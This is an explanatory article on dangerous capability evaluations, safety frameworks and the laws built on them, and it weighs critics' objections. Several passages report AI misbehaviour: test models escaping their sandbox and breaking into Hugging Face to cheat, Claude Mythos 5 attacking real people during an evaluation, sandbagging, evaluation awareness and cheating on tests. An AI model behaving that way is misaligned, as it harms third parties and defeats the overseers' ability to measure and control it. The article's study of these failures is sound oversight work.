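# Critiques of Dangerous Capability Evaluation as a Governance Strategy

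## Dangerous capability evaluations and the rules built on them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or automating AI research. Around 2023, developers began running such tests on frontier models, general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Companies then wrote policies that tie their precautions to the results, and the European Union and several American states have since passed laws that refer to the tests. This arrangement is called evaluation-based governance, and it has many critics. Some doubt that the tests can provide the evidence the policies depend on, some doubt that anyone acts on the results, and some think the whole effort focuses on the wrong risks.

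### What the tests measure

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. It lists nine kinds of dangerous capability, including cyber-offense, manipulation, weapons acquisition, AI development and self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help). It uses "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

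Tests of a model's inclinations, usually called propensity tests or alignment evaluations, might check whether it resists being shut down. Ability and inclination need separate tests because a perfectly obedient model can help a poisoner, while a disobedient one may be too weak to do much damage. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The incident showed the models' capability to carry out such an attack and also their propensity to do so, since nobody had asked them to attack another company.

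A safeguard test measures the protections around a model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block dangerous answers, and testers try to get past both. A model may have all the knowledge a weapon-maker wants and still do well on this test because its filters work. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, because testing a model only after safety training may show little about what the underlying model can do.

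An ordinary benchmark scores a model on a set of tasks, such as graduate-level biology questions, mostly so that people can compare models. By contrast, CSIS considers a skill a dangerous capability only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", so the evaluator has to know what the person misusing the model could already do without it. For example, a model with a top score on a biology exam may help a novice quite a lot but be no help to a trained virologist.

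The policies rely on capability rather than propensity partly because propensity is harder to establish. Testers would have to show that a model behaves well across a huge range of settings, including ones they never thought of. As a cautious shortcut, Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims of its own.

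### One test from start to finish

Biological weapons make a good example, since developers have tested for them from early on and have acted on the results.

Testers begin with a threat scenario, which specifies who wants to cause harm, what they already have and which obstacle the model might remove. In one common scenario, a novice with internet access but no laboratory training tries to produce a dangerous virus. A state program with its own laboratories would need different help, so testing for it requires a different test.

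Testers cannot run the scenario for real, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer and draw on some of the same skills. The cheapest are written questions, such as why a laboratory procedure failed. According to CSIS, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that frontier models outperformed experts on certain troubleshooting tasks of this kind. An uplift study, which costs more, compares how far one group of people gets with the model and how far another gets with the internet alone.

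The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. Evaluators who stop too early will underrate a model. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, the company admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked step-by-step prompting and "best-of-N" sampling, in which the model answers many times and testers keep the best answer. It judged the risk of having substantially underrated its models to be low.

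An evaluation's score can depend heavily on the proxy it uses. Writing a protocol for recovering a virus, for example, takes different skills from carrying it out, which is the step that produces the virus. CSIS cites a study in which nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about one in three of the model group did. But a trial in which 153 participants did physical laboratory work found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure.

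Evaluators compare the scores with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a policy requires new safeguards or limits. Developers usually write thresholds in words. In March 2025, for instance, Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states, and in May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". No formula can determine from an odds ratio whether a model has reached a threshold like these, so someone has to judge the evidence as a whole.

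The last step is a decision about safeguards. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, a model that reached certain thresholds needed a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. Anthropic planned these in layers: checks on who gets access, classifiers that screen prompts and answers as they appear, slower monitoring of finished conversations, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the filters. Separate measures were meant to protect the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, from theft. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

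### From a research proposal to company policy

The Shevlane paper had 21 authors, including academics and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They proposed using evaluation results to help decide whether to train a model, whether to release it, what to tell outsiders and how tightly to guard it. Worrying results, they argued, should be enough to delay a training run or pause one under way. Shevlane and colleagues also asked governments to mandate outside audits and to write the tests into regulation, so that models posing extreme risks would not be deployed. They called evaluation necessary but "not sufficient", and warned that people might trust the results too much. The paper's own list of limitations includes several of the objections that critics now make.

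Companies adopted rules based on these evaluations before governments did. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 was an early example of a safety framework, a developer's published statement of its thresholds, tests and planned responses. More companies published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and twelve had one by 2025. These frameworks center on the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if tests show this capability, then we will take this action". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the full version, in which a company pairs a measurable indicator of risk with a measurable standard for its safeguards. When the indicator reaches its threshold, the safeguards must meet their standard, and if they cannot, the company should pause development or deployment until they do.

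Actual frameworks are looser. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Many commitments were hedged with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", often at the point where a company would have to stop. The scores measure written commitments rather than conduct, and a young field will score poorly on criteria taken from established industries. Still, it is hard to hold a company to a commitment that doesn't firmly state what it will do when a condition is met.

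Companies also revise their frameworks. Anthropic had issued eight versions of its policy by May 2026. The rewrite that took effect in February 2026 dropped an earlier pledge to pause and introduced risk reports, in which the company states how much risk it thinks its deployed models pose.

### The laws

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, attack them to find weaknesses, and document that testing. Providers must also assess and mitigate the risks. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of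 global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The evaluation unit is small for the job, with 36 people according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. After the Hugging Face break-in, 高 reports, the European Parliament's lead member on the Act, Brando Benifei, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

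California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047. Under section 22757.12 of the state's *Business and Professions Code*, large frontier developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that includes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They report separately to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from models they use internally.

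New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The testing duties in New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) are nearly the same as California's, with some passages identical. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration of large developers had opened by November 2026 and that the attorney general had set up a team to enforce the law.

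In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. Its law adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an audit of the developer's compliance, which is different from a new test of its models. The audit and framework duties begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm thinks the three state laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice.

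### What a bad result sets in motion

If a new model scores above its developer's threshold for biological weapons, the consequences depend on what kind of rule the test is part of.

If the test is only meant to inform, the developer reports the result and can still release the model. Customers, journalists, legislators and other readers can respond to the report as they like. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, much of the law's purpose is to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy.

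An if-then commitment goes further because the company promises to add safeguards or hold the model back if an evaluation produces a certain result. Outsiders can check whether the company kept its promise, but the company set the terms itself and can change them.

A test becomes a legal condition when the law forbids release unless the result is acceptable. Drug approval works this way, but none of the laws above quite does. New York came closest with the RAISE Act, which as first signed barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (quoted in Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The legislature then repealed and replaced that text (New York State Senate). New York still sets a condition for operating in the state, but the condition is administrative. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier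 developer disclosure* (2026), the developer must have a current disclosure statement on file and pay its share of the costs.

SB 53 falls between a promise and a legal condition. It sets no pass mark, but it requires a large developer to follow its own written framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. A developer may also change a threshold it finds inconvenient if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU gives regulators more power, since the AI Office can test a model and restrict its access to the market. But an official still has to decide to step in, because a bad score does not block a release by itself.

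### Who is involved

Developers do most of the testing. Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for this, since a company's own researchers know the model best and have the deepest access to it. Government bodies also test models, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Third-party evaluators are organizations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. ARC Evals, since renamed METR, tested GPT-4 and an early Claude before their wider release. Apollo Research and Transluce do related work.

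The field is small, and people move between jobs within it. Since contributing to Ziosi's study of SB 53, one person has joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California emergency office that receives developers' reports under the law.

Critics of dangerous capability evaluations differ widely in their reasons and aims. Campaigners such as PauseAI, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want frontier development halted and see testing as a way to continue it. Investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz want lighter regulation and worry about the cost to smaller companies. The AI Now Institute and others object that focusing on hypothetical catastrophes draws attention away from harms that people already suffer. Many critics also work in the field and want better tests, firmer promises or more independent checking.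 Supporters vary nearly as much. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

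## The case for basing governance on evaluations

Defenders of evaluation-based governance seldom write out their whole argument, but it needs five premises:

1. The right restrictions on an AI model depend on what the model can do.
2. Tests show what a model can do better than its training compute (the amount of calculation that went into training it), expert opinion, or waiting for incidents.
3. The results arrive early enough to act on.
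4. Someone with the power to restrict the model acts on them.
5. Testing does not crowd out measures that would work better.

All five premises must hold, since even an excellent test is useless if the results come too late or nobody responds to them. Later sections examine premises 2 to 5. The case for premises 1 and 2 comes first, because without them there would be no reason to test.

### Why restrictions should follow capability

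Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, makes the fullest case for premise 1 in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. If the model would give that person a substantial chance of producing a catastrophic weapon, for instance more than 10%, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably withholds such advice, even from a determined user. The developer must also guard the weights so well that terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't deploy the model or even store it. Models without this ability are exempt from these requirements, which matters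 because strong safeguards are expensive.

Tying safeguards to evaluation results suits people who disagree about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects one next year gets safeguards soon, while someone who thinks none will ever arrive gives up little beyond the cost of running tests. Companies can also plan ahead. A developer that expects to reach the capability threshold in three years knows how long it has to build better filters and security.

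If-then rules are also one answer to what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve from month to month, while a major law takes years to write and pass and evidence about harm accumulates slowly. Lawmakers who act early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm. With an if-then rule, they can agree now on a response that takes effect only when the evidence reaches a set threshold. Some researchers worry more about acting too early. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), argue that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. An if-then rule can satisfy them too if its threshold is high enough.

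Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper acknowledges that danger depends on more than capability. A model that gives weapons advice is more dangerous if its users can easily get materials such as synthetic DNA, or if its weights are released, because anyone who has the weights can strip out its refusals. A capability that is tolerable behind a company's filters may therefore be intolerable in an open model. Karnofsky also concedes that if-then commitments are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, which people may handle better by noticing them and reacting. Premise 1 is sound for sudden, severe harms that safeguards could prevent, a much narrower category than AI risk in general.

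### Four sources of evidence

Premise 2 is a comparative claim, so it could be true even if tests are quite bad evidence, as long as the alternatives are worse.

| Source | Accuracy | Speed | Cost | Resistance to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low | Available before training starts | Almost nothing | High for the figure, low for what it implies |
| Expert opinion | Unknown until events bear it out | Fast | Low | Low |
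| Incidents | High for what happened, poor as a guide to what hasn't happened yet | After the harm | Falls on the victims and may be enormous | High, though people may still dispute the cause |
| Capability tests | Good for finding an ability, poor for ruling one out | Usually before release | Low for written questions, high for trials with people | Moderate |

Training compute is the easiest to measure. A developer can estimate how many calculations a training run will take before it begins, and a regulator can check the figure without knowing anything about virology or hacking. But compute is a rough guide to ability, and it is becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by letting it do more computation while it works on an answer, which doesn't count as training compute. Any given ability also tends to require less training compute over time,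 so a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models that later developers train with less.

Casper and colleagues still defend compute thresholds. They accept that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, but think it may be the only workable one until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. If a rule only requires developers to register large models, a mistake causes some unnecessary paperwork. This is a good argument for using compute to decide who has to test, but a much weaker one for using it to decide which models a company may release. Casper and colleagues themselves want careful cost-benefit analysis for rules that restrict release.

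Expert opinion is quick and cheap to gather, and it can cover models that nobody has built yet, but no one can check experts' forecasts in advance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe because there is no past data to calibrate the estimates. Opponents can also find an expert who disagrees, or question an expert's motives, as Casper and colleagues do when they point out that five of the seventeen people behind the Bommasani article had company affiliations that it didn't list. (A later version mentioned that some affiliations were missing, without giving them.) Tests still rely on experts to choose the threat scenario and interpret the score, but they give people who disagree a common result to argue about.

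Incidents are the most persuasive evidence because they involve no proxy task. Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, after a recent wave of incidents in which models misbehaved, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety. It is hard to think of a test score that has had such an effect on two companies at once. Those incidents were survivable, though. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a reference point for a catastrophe, with estimates of 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output. An event on that scale is too harmful to rely on for evidence if there is another way to learn about the risk.

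A clean record doesn't prove much either. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Companies may also withhold details of an incident. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company worked on fixing the problem but never published a report on the cause.

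Capability tests measure what a particular model can do, usually before its release and without anyone having to get hurt. They range from cheap written questions to slow, expensive laboratory trials with volunteers. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper suggests making the cheap tests more realistic by having a human expert play a future model and advise volunteers by chat. Testers can then use the transcripts to find where advice helps most and turn those moments into automated questions.

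A model that does badly on written questions probably can't guide a novice through a whole project, which is harder. A good score is much less informative, because a model may know the facts and still be a poor guide. Cheap tests therefore work best on weak models, and developers have to rely on expensive ones as models improve.

Even a randomized trial may not settle how risky a model is. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work that included a well-funded randomized trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this the "grey zone" and says that early language about these policies overestimated how well capability evaluations would inform the world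 about risk. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and led the rewrite that dropped its pledge to pause, so he had a reason to stress the old approach's shortcomings. But he also helped develop that approach, and the facts he reports about the trial are a problem for anyone who defends testing.

Evaluations are also less accurate because test conditions differ from ordinary use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The study did not test dangerous capabilities, but it shows that standard tests can miss large differences in reliability. No test yet provides an upper bound on what a model can do.

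In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht describes disputes over evaluation results as a "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. If testers report that a model schemed against its users under certain conditions, people who were already worried conclude that it can scheme, while skeptics conclude that it did what the testers set it up to do.

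Tests don't rank first on any of the four criteria. Compute is faster and cheaper to measure, and incidents are more convincing. But tests are the only one of the four options that can provide direct evidence about a specific model before it has harmed anyone, and an if-then rule needs that evidence as its trigger. Premise 2 therefore holds for discovering that a model has a dangerous ability, but much less well for establishing that a model lacks one, which a release decision often depends on.

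### How better evidence could lower the risk

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) sets out what a third-party evaluator hopes to achieve. The most direct benefit is that testers find a dangerous model before anyone connects it to the internet or releases it to the public. This is worthwhile even if they miss some dangerous models.

Apollo also expects testing to change safety research. Without good tests, a developer might not discover that its model is misaligned, or pursuing aims nobody intended, until the model causes a disaster, so it would have to get alignment right the first time. Good tests would let the developer find the fault in the laboratory, try a fix and test again, which Apollo describes as turning a "single-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one. Test results could also persuade people outside the companies. For instance, lawmakers who saw a demonstration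 of a model's superhuman hacking skills might require safety measures or slow development down.

The many-shot argument depends on laboratory failures staying contained, and Apollo lists a safe environment for development among its assumptions. The Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test, showed that this assumption can fail. Testing is still far safer than discovering failures after release, but it carries some risk.

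Apollo also wrote that if auditors' recommendations don't lead to safety improvements, "there is not much point in doing audits", so it wanted regulators to have the authority to enforce those recommendations. It wanted regulators, rather than developers, to choose the auditors, because an auditor with only a handful of possible customers has a strong incentive to please them.

### The political argument

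Evaluations have probably spread as much for political reasons as for their accuracy. Leicht considers them a relatively inoffensive policy because they seem scientifically neutral, every political camp can in principle accept them, and they place little burden on industry as long as the requirements stay light. Without them, he argues, much safety policy would be poorly targeted and could easily stall progress and attract political attack.

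Company practice also gave lawmakers a basis for legislation. Williams and Freund observe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Karnofsky had hoped for something like this. In September 2024 he described a process in which companies would experiment for a year or two, industry standards and outside audits would follow, and regulators could then make the proven practices mandatory, perhaps after about two years.

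SB 53 came into force sixteen months later, a little ahead of his schedule. But the law lets developers decide most of what their frameworks contain. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky concedes that no regulation has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. He finds that policymakers are much more willing to require what AI companies already do.

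Testing also builds expertise. A company's own team can usually study only its own models, whereas an outside evaluator gains experience with several developers' systems. Apollo Research expects evaluators to pass that knowledge on to regulators who are drafting standards. The expertise would still be useful if the laws changed, since a government that switched to licensing would also need people who can judge what a model can do.

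The political case explains why governments adopt tests, but it isn't evidence that the tests work. Tests are easy to agree on partly because they rarely restrict anyone. Leicht worries that each time a model is released after an alarming result and causes no visible harm, people become more likely to ignore the next alarming result. He also warns about conflicts of interest, since the same funders often support evaluation organizations and the policy groups that campaign for more evaluations. His example is Dan Hendrycks, who was involved in both drafting SB 1047 and Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. The conflict was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks the effort arguably lost a lot of political support because of it in the meantime.

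### Evidence as a reason to wait

Casper and colleagues object that a demand for evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged him to oppose the bill, arguing in part that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Transformer, an AI policy publication, noted that many people calling for evidence-based policy at the time were skeptical of catastrophic risk and critical of the bill.

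Casper and colleagues compare these arguments with the ones that delayed action on tobacco and climate change. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They also think the existing evidence is biased, because researchers study what is easy to measure, companies choose what to disclose, and the industry employs or funds many of the researchers.

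Casper and colleagues argue that whether a lack of evidence justifies delay depends on the kind of rule a government is considering. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register models, report incidents or document their security. A lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process regulation, because these rules produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government AI institute.

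The fifteen measures include mandatory risk assessments by developers and third parties, so this is hardly an argument against testing. It does show how much the burden of proof matters in an if-then rule. If safeguards are required only when a test demonstrates danger, any uncertainty favors release, and a developer that tests badly gets the most freedom. A more cautious rule requires safeguards once a developer can no longer show that the risk is low. Anthropic followed the more cautious rule in May 2025. In February 2026 it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so the other rule would not yet have triggered safeguards.

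A cautious rule creates its own problems when crossing a threshold has severe consequences. Karnofsky believes that if a model had crossed the next thresholds in Anthropic's old policy, the company could not have built the required safeguards in time without a long pause. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but a rule that penalizes a developer for honestly reporting a dangerous capability will make the tests less trustworthy.

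### Whether the science is ready

By September 2026, many people wanted third parties to verify companies' promises to slow down and to audit their safety policies. Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, thinks such work is valuable in principle but that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those tests. Most of what companies say about this risk is too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute.

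Cotra wants third parties to investigate open questions the way scientists do and to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, which are difficult to share privately for social and legal reasons. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from moving fast than company employees do, could help set standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which they can't do if they see only a verdict.

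Her objection is strongest for loss of control, the risk she is writing about. Claims about misuse can be more precise, because an uplift study can measure how much a model helps novices, even if one study doesn't settle the overall risk. Still, under current laws the public mostly gets summaries, which don't let an outside scientist check the evaluator's reasoning.

Publishing test questions also lets developers train their models on them, deliberately or not, so Apollo Research suggests keeping some tests secret from developers. Evaluators could still be partly open by publishing questions once they stop using them. They would then need a steady supply of new ones, and the public would have to take the latest results on trust until the questions were published. METR published its methods when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but Cotra acknowledges that METR held back its prompts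 and code.

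## What test results can and cannot prove

A company that wants to release a model without special safeguards usually has to argue that the model can't do something dangerous, but tests are much better at showing what a model can do than what it can't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the fullest account of this mismatch. Barnett and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants frontier AI development halted, but the core of their argument doesn't depend on that aim.

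### Lower and upper bounds

If a model exploits a software flaw during a test, it can exploit at least some flaws of that kind. This result sets a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have written poor prompts, given it the wrong tools or stopped too early. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, so a failure doesn't establish an upper bound. But anyone who says a model is safe because it is too weak needs an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't justify such a claim on their own. They don't expect more thorough testing to fix this as long as testers can only observe what a model does.

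Their main example comes from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, a common type of memory error. The Naptime project then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organizes its work. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone who relied on the original score would have badly underestimated the model.

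That comparison is from 2024, and Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might need less scaffolding, though they were very uncertain. The testers' tools also mattered in a 2025 exercise that looked for hidden aims rather than abilities. Several teams examined a model to find an objective its developers had secretly trained into it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, report that teams with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, did materially better than a team without access to the data.

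A model that fails every part of a dangerous task may still be unsafe, because it might learn the missing skills from instructions or examples in its prompt (in-context learning).

A success can also mislead. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, testers can expect a similar score on other questions from that set, but the result may not carry over to real attacks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These were research tasks rather than dangerous ones, but they suggest that a lower bound on a model's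 ability set by tidy tasks may not hold for messy ones. Models also sometimes pass a test only by cheating.

### The assumptions behind a negative result

Testers have to make several assumptions before treating a model's failure on a dangerous capability test as evidence of safety. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) consider whether anyone could justify them, both for people misusing a model and for a model causing harm on its own.

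| Assumption | What must be true | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat coverage | Testers have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm | Possible with expert help, but hard against states | Much harder, since a model may notice routes that people miss |
| Proxy validity | A model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous one | Possible if testers understand the threat as well as attackers do | No clear way to justify it |
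| Elicitation | Testers have drawn out the relevant abilities | Possible if testers have better access than attackers | Testers must get close to the model's true limit, and nobody knows how to show that they have |

Proxy validity is a hard condition to meet. Suppose a model failed written questions about growing a virus but could still coach a novice by looking at photographs of each step. The written test would then rule nothing out, however carefully the testers ran it. Predicting what future models can do requires further assumptions, including that precursor capabilities (lesser abilities that serve as warning signs) will appear before the dangerous ones.

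Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and to have outside experts review the justifications. They think development of high-risk systems should stop unless the assumptions very probably hold. Because they think many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, this rule might halt frontier development almost immediately. A government that didn't want a halt could still make developers publish their assumptions, so that officials would at least know what a company's safety claim depends on.

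### How much a negative result should reassure

A negative result is stronger evidence that a model is not dangerous when the test catches a larger share of dangerous models. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. A test flags 70% of the models that have this ability and 5% of the models that don't. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would have the ability and 800 would not. The test would clear 60 of the 200 and 760 of the 800, so 60 of the 820 models it cleared, or about 7%, would have the ability.

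If the detection rate were only 30%, the test would miss 140 dangerous models and clear the same 760 harmless ones. About 16% of the cleared models would then be dangerous, only slightly below the experts' initial estimate of 20%. If the detection rate fell to 5%, the test would flag dangerous and harmless models equally often, and the experts would learn nothing from the result. To bring the share of dangerous models among those cleared down to 1%, the test could miss only about 4% of dangerous models.

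Positive results are stronger evidence. With a 70% detection rate, 78% of flagged models would be dangerous, and even with a 30% rate, 60% would be. A mediocre test can therefore be worth running for its positive results, even though its negative results provide little assurance.

Several tests are better than one if they have different weaknesses. In the same example, two tests with 70% detection rates would leave a risk of about 2% if both came back negative and their errors were unrelated. But if both testing teams lacked the same tool, the second result would add little. A more basic problem is that nobody knows the detection rate of a real test. To measure it, testers would need models they already knew to be dangerous. Exercises with planted objectives or abilities are a partial substitute.

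Testers can also put an upper limit on how often a model succeeds at a task. If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, its true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, according to the statistical rule of three. In a hypothetical test with 60 straight failures, the limit is about 5%, because a model that succeeded 5% of the time would have a less than 5% chance (0.95^60) of failing all 60 attempts.

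This limit applies only to tasks of the same kind, attempted with the same tools. Nobody could have predicted how well GPT-4 Turbo would do with Naptime's setup from any number of trials with its original one. Even a 5% success rate may be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying, because 60 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. Bringing the limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row, which may be practical for automated questions but not for laboratory trials with volunteers.

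### Models that recognize a test

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, the test's detection rate may fall. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness that a model states in its answer or reasoning from awareness that shows only in its internal activity. Neither kind spoils a test if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects one, as Anthropic asks its Claude models to do in their constitution. A model that was just as suspicious in ordinary use would also have trouble behaving well only during tests.

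Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of being tested affects what its models do. According to cheema, it used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of automated behavioral audits. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored that high on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how, or how much, this awareness changed the models' behavior.

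An incident in July 2026 suggests that a model can behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its targets through software or services they rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests that it thought the situation was simulated.

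The main concern with capability tests is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A model might recognize a hacking test and fail it on purpose, and its developer might then give it weaker protections than it needs. As Seth and Sankarapu point out, a model that successfully hides something during testing produces the same record as a model with nothing to hide. Sandbagging may also be worst in more capable models, where it matters most, since they are probably better at recognizing tests and at underperforming convincingly.

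Testers can try to reveal a hidden ability by training the model further. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known security flaws, because humans can supply examples of how to exploit them. It wouldn't work for attacks that no human has discovered, since there would be no examples to train on.

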